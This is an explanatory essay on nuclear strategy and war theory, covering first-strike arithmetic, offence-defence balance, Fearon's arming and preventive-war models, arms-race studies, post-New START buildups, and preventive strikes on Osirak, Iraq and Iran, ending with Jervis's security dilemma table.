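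The attacker also faces risks that the averages don't show. Even if each silo has a 0.96 chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 100 is under 2 percent. If each warhead's chance of destroying its target falls from 0.8 to 0.5, 25 missiles survive on average, with 250 warheads. The calculation assumes that warheads fail independently, but a flaw in the guidance system might make most of them miss together, and no country has ever tested such an attack at full scale. If each side had 1,000 ten-warhead missiles, a first strike would still destroy 96 percent of them, but 400 warheads would survive instead of 40. This is why Schelling thought that two large missile forces might be safer than two small ones.

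### Is it easier to attack or to defend?

For armies and navies, analysts use a broader idea called the offence-defence balance, which is how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Van Evera (1998) suggests two measures in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*. One is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources. The other is how large a resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. Defending is nearly always easier by either measure, so when Van Evera calls offence "dominant" he means only that conquest is easier than usual.

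The offence-defence balance is distinct from a first-strike advantage, but it affects how much that advantage matters. Suppose a surprise attack turns a two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. Van Evera points out that the attacker would still be too weak to conquer if doing so takes three times the defender's forces, but strong enough if it takes only one and a half times.

Measuring the balance in a real case is much harder. Scholars disagree about whether to count weapons alone or also doctrine, geography and nationalism, and Van Evera adds alliances. They also disagree about whether the balance describes an era or one pair of states, and whether it applies to single campaigns or entire wars. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe give the example of German armoured divisions in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. Tanks favoured the attacker far more when they could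 race ahead of the infantry and encircle an enemy than when they moved at walking pace. An inventory of equipment would not have shown the difference. Historians also risk circular reasoning if they infer from an attack's success that attacking was easy.

Nuclear weapons make the concept even harder to apply. They make it easy to destroy a country but no easier to occupy one. If both sides have second-strike forces, conquest is nearly impossible, so by Van Evera's definition the defence is very strong even though there is no defence against the missiles.

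Van Evera argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, and he gives ten reasons. Some are direct: an easy victory is tempting, and a surprise attack gains more. Others work through diplomacy. When borders are hard to defend, a small gain can lead to a larger one, so governments resist minor losses fiercely and try to present rivals with faits accomplis. They keep more secrets, which makes agreements harder to verify. They also build more weapons, including more offensive ones. Van Evera expects the same effects when governments merely believe that conquest is easy. He tests the theory on Europe and the United States since 1789 and on ancient China, and finds that beliefs about how easy conquest was had even larger effects than how easy it actually was.

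Fearon objected in a 1995 conference paper that easy conquest should also make governments more careful, because they could lose everything in a war. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers in history have argued this way. That is a fair point about the arguments governments make, but a government that stays out of a dangerous quarrel may leave no record of its reasons. Three cases in which one scholar judged both the offence-defence balance and its effects cannot settle the question. If offence dominance is more often imagined than real, as Van Evera also believes, correcting military planners' beliefs may do more good than changing their weapons.

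### Arming until a breakout no longer pays

States decide how much to arm with the danger of attack in mind. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models this with two states that decide in every period whether to build one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. Arms accumulate. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many units as its rival, and the loser disappears.

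Suppose a state needs m times its rival's arms to attack, m is 1.5, and both states have two units. If one builds a third while the other does not, it has just enough to attack, and does. If both have three units, building one more gives a ratio of only four to three, or 1.33, which is too small. As long as building is cheap enough and conquest tempting enough, both states build up to three units and then stop. In general, each stops at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(m − 1). Keeping the peace therefore takes more arms when attacking is easier, with each state needing one unit if m is 3 and eleven if m is 1.1.

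A "unit" is whatever one state can build before the other notices and responds. The worse the monitoring, the larger a breakout can be and the higher the level of arms at which both sides can safely stop. The threat of resuming the race cannot enforce a treaty that holds arms below this level, because a state that cheats may eliminate its rival before the rival can respond. Fearon suggests that arms control may do more good by improving monitoring.

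In this model, an arms race between equals keeps the peace, and falling behind invites attack. The danger comes from the future cost of the race. In a second version, where a larger force only improves the odds of winning, equal rivals in one example stop at three units each. When Fearon makes an advantage in arms more decisive, they cannot safely stop before six. Rivals that start with three units or fewer then prefer to fight immediately at even odds, because building up to six would cost too much, not because they fear a surprise attack. Rivals that already have four or five units build up to six and stay at peace.

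The results change if one state wants territory and the other wants only to be safe. The peaceful state usually builds enough to deter its rival, which ends the race. In one of Fearon's examples, the overall chance of war is about 1.5 percent, but it rises to 46 percent if both states have already built once. When such a race ends peacefully, the peaceful state has at least as many weapons as its greedy rival, and usually more, so an observer who took the larger arsenal as a sign of aggression would mistake the peaceful state for the greedy one.

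Fearon's draft leaves out any advantage from striking first. In his model, equal forces eventually become stable because a small lead no longer matters. The silo example shows that equal forces can still be unstable. Each side has 100 ten-warhead missiles, yet whichever struck first could destroy 96 percent of the other's force. Matching a rival missile for missile would not produce the stability Fearon describes, though building submarines might.

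### Whether easier attack is always worse

Bressler and colleagues extend a later model by Fearon and find that states do best when defence is very strong, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. As attack becomes easier, deterrence requires more spending, which makes states poorer even if no war occurs. Once war becomes unavoidable, however, making attack even easier improves their average outcome, because extra weapons matter less than being the attacker. States then buy fewer weapons and fight shorter wars. Outcomes are worst under intermediate conditions, where armies are expensive and wars are long and destructive.

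The simplest version of the model shows why an expensive peace can be worse than a war. In this example, each state has yearly resources of 1 and values next year's payoff at 90 percent of this year's. The disputed issues are worth 0.2, ruling the loser's territory is worth 0.8, and a war costs the winner 0.1 a year. If arms take 10 percent of resources, peace is worth 1.00 a year to each state, while a war at even odds is worth 0.95. If arms take 20 percent, peace is worth 0.90 and war 0.94, because the winner can stop paying for an army.

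Bressler and colleagues cite Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century before new weapons and organisation allowed three leaders to unify the country, and China, where a nine-year campaign by the Qin state ended an era of wars that had begun in 475 BC. Conquest unified both countries and brought Japan a long peace. But the average of 0.94 includes a loser that gets nothing after the war, and the model counts outcomes for states, not the people killed. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution, listing invasions that leaders expected to win quickly but that turned into years of attrition, including Japan's attack on Korea in 1592 and Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980. They think peaceful federation is better than conquest.

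This result is a good reason not to assume that a shift towards attack always makes states worse off. It offers little reassurance about nuclear weapons, because the benefit depends on quick wars doing little damage, and a nuclear war could destroy both countries in an afternoon.

### What superiority buys

A government may want a force that favours the attacker even if it never intends to attack. Matthew Kroenig argued in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that the better-armed side gets its way more often in crises. He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in which both sides let the risk of war grow until one backs down.

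Suppose either side would lose 20 units by giving way, while in a war the superior side would lose 100 and the inferior side 200. The superior side can then tolerate a 20 percent risk of war, but its opponent can tolerate only 10 percent and should give way first. Kroenig compared the two sides in 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads achieved its aims a little over half the time, while the side with fewer did so about one time in six.

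Once both sides have second-strike forces, their losses in a war may be much closer. If giving way would cost each side 20, and a war would cost one side 100 and the other 105, they can tolerate risks of war of 20 and 19 percent. A difference in what is at stake then easily outweighs the difference in arsenals. If giving way would cost the inferior side 30 instead of 20, it can tolerate a risk of 29 percent and should outlast its opponent. In 1982 six of Kennedy's senior advisers said that American superiority had not been a critical factor in the Cuban missile crisis, because a nuclear war would already have been a catastrophe for both countries. Their explanation fits this arithmetic, though they may have had their own reasons for giving it twenty years later.

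Kroenig's sample is also small, and it counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 coercive threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear weapons, including superior arsenals, did not help states make successful threats. Both findings can be true, because in many crises states are trying to keep something rather than take it. Governments also choose which crises to enter, so the weaker side may take part mainly when it cares a great deal or misjudges its opponent.

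Even if Kroenig is right that superiority helps in bargaining, it has a drawback. The superior side would suffer less in a war largely because it could destroy many of its opponent's weapons before they were used, and that ability also widens the gap between F and S. Kroenig replies that the weaker side has no reason to strike early, since it would bring ruin on itself without disarming its rival. This is true as long as the weaker side believes that waiting is safe. If it expects to lose its weapons within the hour, the alternative to striking first is being disarmed, and it may decide to strike.

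### Do arms races lead to war?

Historians and political scientists have tried to answer this by counting cases. According to Fearon, these studies typically find only 20 to 30 arms races involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War, so the results depend heavily on how researchers count.

Michael Wallace began the modern debate with *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which covered 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent), a very large difference for research on war.

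Critics noticed that Wallace had divided large wars into pairs of countries, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. In 1983 Paul Diehl counted such wars differently and looked for pairs of states that had both increased military spending by at least 8 percent a year over three years. Of his 86 disputes, 12 followed such a buildup, and 3 of those (25 percent) became wars, compared with 10 of the other 74 (14 percent). The gap was smaller than Wallace's, and one fewer war after a buildup would have reduced the 25 percent to 17.

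Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) applied both kinds of measure to one list of disputes. She found that disputes during mutual buildups tended to end in war, either immediately or within five years. In later work, she found this pattern among major powers before the Second World War but not after it, when nuclear weapons may have made leaders more careful.

All three studied only states that were already in a dispute, so they would have missed any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding one. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead started from a list of rival states between 1816 and 1993, whether or not they were in a dispute. They still found disputes and wars more likely during arms races. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl then argued in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011) that much of the connection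 comes from rivalry itself, since rivals are more likely both to race and to fight. They found that arms races were associated with a higher risk of war mainly in long-standing rivalries.

Reverse causation remains a problem. Governments arm because they expect to fight, so war could follow a buildup that did nothing to cause it. Comparing rivals with other rivals helps, but it does not account for what a government knew when it ordered the weapons. Fearon's model raises another difficulty. If a state had to arm to prevent an attack, the record shows an arms race followed by peace, and nobody can observe the war that would have happened if the state had not armed.

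These studies also measure how quickly military spending grows rather than which weapons it buys. They count a missile submarine that an enemy cannot find the same as an equally expensive missile that can destroy silos, although the two have opposite effects on crisis stability. The statistics are moderately good evidence that arms races and wars tend to occur together, but they provide almost no evidence about first-strike weapons in particular.

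The naval race between Britain and France, Gavin's counterexample, did involve a fear of surprise attack. Steamships could cross the Channel whatever the wind, and British politicians worried that a French army might land before the Royal Navy could gather. France launched the armoured warship *Gloire* in 1859, and Britain responded by launching the larger *Warrior* a year later and building forts around its naval bases. In the same decades, the two countries fought as allies against Russia in the Crimea. Gavin notes that both went to war with powers they were not racing. Gavin also notes that a major study of the American and Soviet arsenals, based on classified records, found that arms racing explained few of either side's decisions.

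One peaceful arms race cannot disprove a tendency, but it shows that rivals can build up arms against each other for decades, with some reason to fear a surprise attack, and still have no quarrel that either thinks is worth a war. Britain could also afford to outbuild France, and its forts made a French landing harder without threatening the French coast.

### The buildups of 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two largest arsenals have no binding caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

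The United States and Russia could both put more warheads on the missiles they already have. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of the treaty's end, estimates that a maximum effort could nearly double both arsenals, though it considers this highly unlikely. Each of the 400 American land-based missiles now carries one warhead, but The War Zone's *What the sunset of key U.S.-Russia nuclear deal could mean* notes that they were designed to carry three. About half of them still could. If the United States also refilled 50 empty silos, the force could reach 800 warheads.

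At the rates in the silo example, an attacker would have to fire 800 warheads at today's 400 American missiles and would destroy 384 American warheads. After the upload, the attacker would fire 900 and destroy 768. The larger American force would threaten Russian silos more, but it would also be a much more tempting target.

Adding warheads to American submarines would have a different effect, because submarines at sea would probably survive an attack. The Federation of American Scientists thinks adding 400 to 500 is realistic, and loading them would take many months. Bombers are the fastest option. Up to 800 weapons are available for them, and crews could load hundreds within days or weeks. But a loaded bomber on the ground is as exposed as the bombers that worried Wohlstetter. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its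 bombers.

The treaty's inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia ended its exchange of data in 2023. Satellites and other intelligence still reveal a good deal. American officials judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it. But silos are far easier to count by satellite than the warheads inside a missile. In Fearon's model, this uncertainty increases the breakout each side has to guard against, and so the number of weapons each needs to feel safe.

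China was never part of New START. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, citing the US Defense Department, puts China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads, nearly three times what it was in 2020, and on course for 1,000 by 2030. If 4 percent of the warheads survived an attack, as in the silo example, China would have 8 left from a stockpile of 200, 24 from 600 and 40 from 1,000. A defence able to stop 30 warheads would stop all retaliation by the two smaller forces but not by the largest. Real survival rates would differ because some Chinese missiles are on submarines and mobile launchers and some warheads are in storage, but the calculation shows how a frightened government could justify the whole expansion.

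The same Chinese expansion can look threatening to Washington, which also has to deter Russia. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, a White House official, said the United States might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. The WDEF report *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* puts the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 warheads each, so China would remain far behind both even with 1,000.

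American missile defence plans add to the pressure. The Golden Dome programme would combine ground-based interceptors with weapons in orbit that shoot down missiles in flight. According to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, the programme is expected to cost $185 billion, and 12 companies won contracts worth up to $3.2 billion in April 2026 to develop the orbital interceptors. The first flight demonstrations are due in 2027, according to Jamison's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (2026).

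The system may never be built in that form. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the orbital network alone could cost more than $700 billion, according to the Russian news site The Insider, and the general in charge has said he would drop the interceptors if they proved too expensive. In November the Pentagon removed several firms from parts of the competition after poor early results.

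Rivals have to plan for the possibility that Golden Dome works, because new missiles also take years to build. China and Russia objected to it in a joint statement in May 2025, as Liu reported in *China and Russia accuse US of raising risk of nuclear war*. That autumn, Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year and asked the United States in return not to build up its missile defences, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fakti.bg. Donald Trump called the offer a good idea, but Washington never formally answered it.

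On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that they set no timetable and made no commitment to reduce their arsenals. China has long resisted joining such negotiations, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

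## Attacking a rival before it grows stronger

A government that sees a rival's forces growing can try to match them, or it can attack while it is still ahead, an option the Joint Chiefs invited Eisenhower to consider in 1954. A government that starts such a preventive war may know that its rival is peaceful today but fear what its own position will be in a few years.

Fearon thinks the preventive motive has been more common and more important than the preemptive one. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. The claim is sweeping, and governments that start wars often call them necessary. Preventive war again raises Fearon's question of why two sides that can both foresee a shift in power don't make a deal instead.

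### A promise that nobody can enforce

Fearon argues that a rising state's promise not to exploit its future strength is worthless, because no court or police force will hold the state to it once it is strong. Economists call this a commitment problem. In his model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, when its rival can demand more and it can no longer refuse. It does not fear that the rival will attack later.

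In this scenario, both governments know each other's strength and motives exactly, and neither is unusually greedy. The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have no reason to fight now.

German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russia could in principle have promised to hold back, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He does not claim that fear of decline caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. But this fear made them much more willing to risk a Russian refusal.

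### How large a shift leads to war

Suppose two states are dividing something that yields 1 a year. The declining state has a chance p1 of winning a war this year and a lower chance p2 in every later year. The winner keeps everything for good, but war reduces each side's payoff by c in every year that follows. Both sides value next year's payoff at d times this year's. Once the rising state is stronger, it will offer the declining state only what that state could get by fighting, which is p2 − c a year.

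The most the rising state can do today is hand over everything. The declining state attacks even so if

p1 − d × p2 > (1 − d)(1 + c).

This is Fearon's condition with the cost of war spread over the years. If p1 is 0.7, d is 0.9 and c is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.12. With d at 0.9, a payoff of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today, so a war now, which yields an average of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 a year, is worth 5.

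If p2 is 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.52 and the declining state attacks, because its rival would leave it with nothing from next year and peace is worth only the 1 it receives today. If p2 is 0.65, the left-hand side is 0.115 and the declining state does not attack. Peace then gives it 1 today and later income worth 4.05, for a total of 5.05, slightly more than it would get from war.

The attack in the first case leaves the two states with 6 between them, when they could have shared 10. The rising state can expect only 1 of that 6. It would gladly have promised its rival more than half of everything forever to avoid the war, but the rival could not have believed the promise.

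If the declining state's chance of winning still falls from 0.7 to 0.2, but in ten yearly steps of 0.05, it never attacks. The rising state has to give it 95 percent of what they are dividing in the first year and only half by the last step, but it can make each of these concessions when it is due. The declining state ends up just as weak as it did in the sudden case, but it has no reason to attack along the way because the rising state can compensate it within a year for a small loss of power, though not for a huge one.

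If power shifts the other way, the two states swap roles and the same condition applies. The declining state need not be the stronger one. With the same d and c, a state whose chance of winning is about to drop from 0.4 to 0.2 will attack, although it will probably lose. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when what a state can secure by force shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. He applies the same rule to preemption, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

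In the example, a fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.64 in one year would be enough for war, which seems far too small a shift. So small a fall is enough because the rising state makes all the offers and therefore keeps all the gains from avoiding war. In Powell's version of the preventive case, the declining state makes the offers. If it did so here, with the other numbers unchanged, its chance would have to fall below about 0.24 for it to attack. The danger of a given shift therefore depends heavily on which state has more bargaining power, and observers can't easily measure that.

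Powell also assumes that war can destroy part of what is in dispute. For very patient states, a war that destroys a fifth of it is worth starting only if the chance of winning would otherwise drop by more than 0.25. If war destroys half or more, no drop is large enough to justify war. This is a strong reason to expect restraint between states with second-strike forces, however fast one of them is rising. It does not protect a state whose weapons are not ready yet, because an attacker hopes to strike before that state can inflict such losses.

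### Arming out of sight

Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that a government chooses to start, rather than from processes such as economic growth. If the rival can see the programme perfectly, the threat of attack deters the government from starting it, and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it, a government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon only once it is finished. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence, and its target may be a country that was building nothing.

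A simple example shows how easily a government can attack a country that has no weapons programme. Suppose an attack would cause the attacker losses of 20 and reliably end any programme, while living with the finished weapon would cause losses of 100. Attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance that a programme exists is above 20 percent. Of the attacks launched just above that threshold, about four in five would hit a country without a programme. If new aircraft or better missiles cut the losses from attacking to 5, the threshold drops to 5 percent, and about nineteen in twenty attacks launched just above it would be mistakes. Countries are also less likely to arm when a rival can attack with smaller losses, so there may be fewer programmes to find. But a government cannot avoid mistakes simply by waiting for proof, since a rival that knows it will wait has more reason to build in secret.

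### One reactor, and a whole country's programme

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad, before it was loaded with fuel. All the aircraft returned. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate. Osirak was an unusually easy target, a single expensive building in a known location.

The longer-term results of the Osirak raid are less clear. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one because of it, though by a slower technical route. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large uranium enrichment effort that foreign intelligence services had mostly missed. Defenders of the raid can fairly answer that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But it is doubtful that the reactor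 would have given it one by then, because French technicians and international inspectors would have been working there.

American officials had considered a much larger attack of this kind in 1963 and 1964, when China was close to its first nuclear test. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. The following spring Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. He also doubted that the United States had located every important plant, and China could rebuild what it lost within a few years.

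In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear plants, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it contained enriched uranium, which they had not thought China could produce yet. Bombing the plants they considered most urgent might well have left the first bomb untouched.

In the model's terms, the planner thought p2 was not much lower than p1, because China would remain far weaker than the United States for many years after its first test. He may also have reached this judgment because the attack looked so difficult, and the documents are not enough to fully separate the two reasons.

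### Iraq in 2003

The administration of George W. Bush made a preventive case for invading Iraq, though it spoke of preemption. In January 2003 Bush rejected the view that the United States should wait until the threat was imminent. According to an American intelligence estimate of October 2002, Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if left alone.

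UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 they reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991, and it found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about whether he had such weapons, partly to deter Iran.

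The Iraq War closely fits Debs and Monteiro's argument, although the United States also had other reasons for removing Saddam, and the attacks of September 2001 had changed its view of what it could tolerate. The invasion was easy, and Baghdad fell in three weeks. Nearly 4,500 Americans and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the occupation, which lasted until 2011. A planner who had counted only the losses and expense of reaching Baghdad would have set the threshold for attack far too low.

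### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack. The operation succeeded against known buildings. According to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, the American strikes wrecked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, destroyed metallurgy facilities at Isfahan and left few valuable nuclear targets standing.

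Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons and enough for as many as ten bombs. Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites after the attacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could no longer say how large the stockpile was or where Iran kept it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Inspectors had been due to visit a third enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on the day Israel attacked. The Arms Control Association notes that they cancelled the visit and that the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is.

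On 28 February 2026, the day after that report on the missing stockpile reached the press, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Donald Trump said the aim was to "eliminate imminent threats", which would make the attack preemptive, but the public evidence fits prevention better. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* quotes an American intelligence assessment that Iran had been "intending to try to recover" from the damage to its nuclear sites. It also quotes the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, who said days after the attack that he had no evidence of a structured weapons programme. In October Grossi told the Security Council that his agency had seen no repair work at the damaged sites since June 2025 (The Straits Times, *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired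 US-bombed sites*, 2026). These statements are compatible, because Iran may have meant to rebuild without having started, and satellite images of the old sites would not reveal a new one in a tunnel elsewhere.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave two further reasons. He said that Iran was building up missiles and drones as a "shield" around its nuclear programme. This applies the preventive argument to retaliation, since it calls for attacking before the target can do too much damage in return. He also said that Washington had to act before Israel struck and Iran hit back at American forces. With so many official explanations, it is hard to tell which one determined the decision.

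The shield already existed to some extent. Iran fired at targets in several countries, and its threats and attacks largely halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). Forty-two American aircraft were lost or damaged in a 40-day campaign, according to Dawn's *Congressional report details losses of 42 US aircraft in Iran campaign* (2026). A later edition of the Congressional Research Service report gives an official estimate of $38 billion for American operations up to 1 August. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June stopped most of the fighting without settling the dispute. In early December, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that oil prices were more than 30 percent above their prewar level and that ships in the strait were still under attack. Israel had faced almost no consequences of this kind for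 its attack on Osirak.

The attacks have also made a settlement less credible. The Congressional Research Service (2026) records that talks in the spring of 2025 and in February 2026 stalled over enrichment, and that military action interrupted or followed both. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining state cannot rely on the rising state's promises. Here Iran also has to consider whether the stronger side will keep its promises, and whether inspectors' reports would help an attacker find targets. Tehran said in November that inspections could not resume under threat of attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Yeni Şafak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal* reported that Trump told Fox News he was inclined to strike again after the New Year if there was no deal, though CBS News also reports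 him arguing that the American blockade of Iranian ports makes both a deal and further American strikes unnecessary. Two wars have destroyed most of the programme that inspectors could see and left nobody outside Iran sure about the rest. It is too early to say whether they have made an Iranian bomb less likely.

### Why most rising powers escaped attack

Preventive attacks like these attract attention because they are unusual. Britain did not attack the United States as the American economy overtook its own in the nineteenth century. Eight countries built nuclear weapons after the United States did and still have them, and no one attacked their nuclear facilities before they had their first bombs.

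Economic growth is uncertain, and it usually resembles the ten small steps in the example more than the sudden fall. A government that attacks accepts the harm of war now to avoid a decline that may never come. Many Americans, for example, wrongly expected the Soviet economy to overtake theirs in the 1960s. A nuclear weapons programme can shift power much faster than growth does, which may explain why the clearest recent preventive attacks have targeted suspected weapons programmes.

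Fear of retaliation protects some states even before they have nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but chose to negotiate, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. Iraq had no comparable way to retaliate when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Iran did have one in 2026 and was attacked anyway, so the ability to hurt an attacker does not always prevent an attack.

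Fearon notes that a rising state may also gain by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away, since that can avert an attack. The European powers once had a custom called compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains. Compensation works only with forms of power that a state can hand over, such as land, and not with the knowledge of how to build a bomb.

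The declining state has options between war and doing nothing. It can find allies, restrict trade or strengthen its own forces. The central case in *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is a declining state that does not know whether its rival's aims conflict with its own. In the article's model, limited containment leaves a hostile rival less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. That evidence can be strong enough to prevent war even when power is shifting a great deal. Preventive war is rational in the model only when the declining state knows that its rival's aims are incompatible with its own. However, a peaceful rival may see the containment itself as hostile and arm in response.

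## What an arms buildup reveals about intentions

Whether a government should contain a rising rival, attack it or leave it alone depends on what the rival wants. Governments can rarely read each other's internal documents, but they can usually see some of each other's weapons. In January 1939 Mussolini assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain answered that German forces were already too strong for any group of powers to attack successfully, and asked why Germany could want more weapons. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the exchange to show how governments infer a rival's aims from its weapons. A state that only wanted safety would have stopped building by then, so Germany presumably wanted something else.

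Chamberlain was right about Germany, but the same reasoning can mislead. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted to limit Japan to 60 percent of American heavy cruiser strength, while Japan asked for 70 percent. A Japanese spokesman said the difference would allow America to attack, so the Japanese public would conclude that America wanted to keep that option. American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's control of its own waters. Yet the United States also had a defensive motive, because it then ruled the Philippines and could not protect them without a fleet that threatened Japan's home islands.

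### How far a purchase should change an estimate

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is aggressive and a 70 percent chance that it is merely fearful. The rival then buys offensive weapons. How much the observer should learn from this depends on how often each kind of state buys such weapons.

Suppose that of 1,000 rivals like this one, 300 are aggressive and 700 are fearful. If 90 percent of the aggressive states buy offensive weapons but only 10 percent of the fearful ones do, there are 270 aggressive buyers and 70 fearful buyers. A purchase therefore raises the probability that a rival is aggressive from 30 percent to 270/340, or 79 percent.

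Suppose that 300 of 1,000 states are aggressive and 700 are fearful, and that all the aggressive states and 90 percent of the fearful ones buy offensive weapons. There are then 300 aggressive buyers and 630 fearful buyers, so the chance that a buyer is aggressive is 300/930, or 32 percent. The chance was already 30 percent before the purchase, so an observer learns almost nothing from it about the buyer's intentions.

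The strength of a buildup as evidence of intent depends only on the ratio between the two buying rates, which is 9 to 1 in the first case and 10 to 9 in the second. When attack is much easier than defence, a frightened state may be able to protect itself only with the weapons an aggressor would choose, so its buying rate rises towards the aggressor's. The new weapons are still dangerous and the observer may have to respond to them, but it learns little from the buildup about why the rival bought them.

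Watching a rival for longer does not help much. Even if each purchase were independent evidence, ten of them at the second pair of rates would raise the estimate to only 55 percent. In practice the same fear could explain all ten purchases, so 55 percent is too high.

The observer also has to guess how often aggressive and fearful states buy such weapons, and its guess depends on how frightening it believes its own forces are. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told a Senate committee that NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression. He added that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. An observer who believes this will assume that peaceful rivals have nothing to fear and seldom arm. Suppose that 90 percent of aggressive states and 90 percent of fearful ones would buy the weapons,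 but the observer assumes that only 10 percent of fearful ones would. After a purchase, it will raise its estimate of the chance that the rival is aggressive from 30 percent to 79 percent, when it should have left the estimate unchanged.

Jervis regards this failure of empathy as one of the main things that make the security dilemma worse. He also describes the opposite mistake, treating an aggressor as a frightened state, which British leaders made in the 1930s. Partly because of their views about the causes of the First World War, they were inclined to believe that Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances.

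### Jervis's four combinations

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance and on distinguishability, which is how well observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. The balance affects how many fearful states need offensive weapons, while distinguishability affects whether those states can buy defensive weapons instead and whether an observer would notice if they did.

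| Combination | What follows | Example | Nuclear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack easier, forces look alike | Fearful states arm and behave like aggressors | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Vulnerable missiles with several warheads each |
| Defence easier, forces look alike | States can be fairly safe, but their weapons reveal little about their aims | Most periods of history | Well-protected missiles with one warhead each |
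| Attack easier, forces look different | Fearful states can show what they are, but may find defence too expensive | None; the case is hypothetical | Missile submarines that the other side can find |
| Defence easier, forces look different | Fearful states are safe, and aggressors give themselves away | Europe in the 1900s, had its leaders understood their weapons | Missile submarines that nobody can find |

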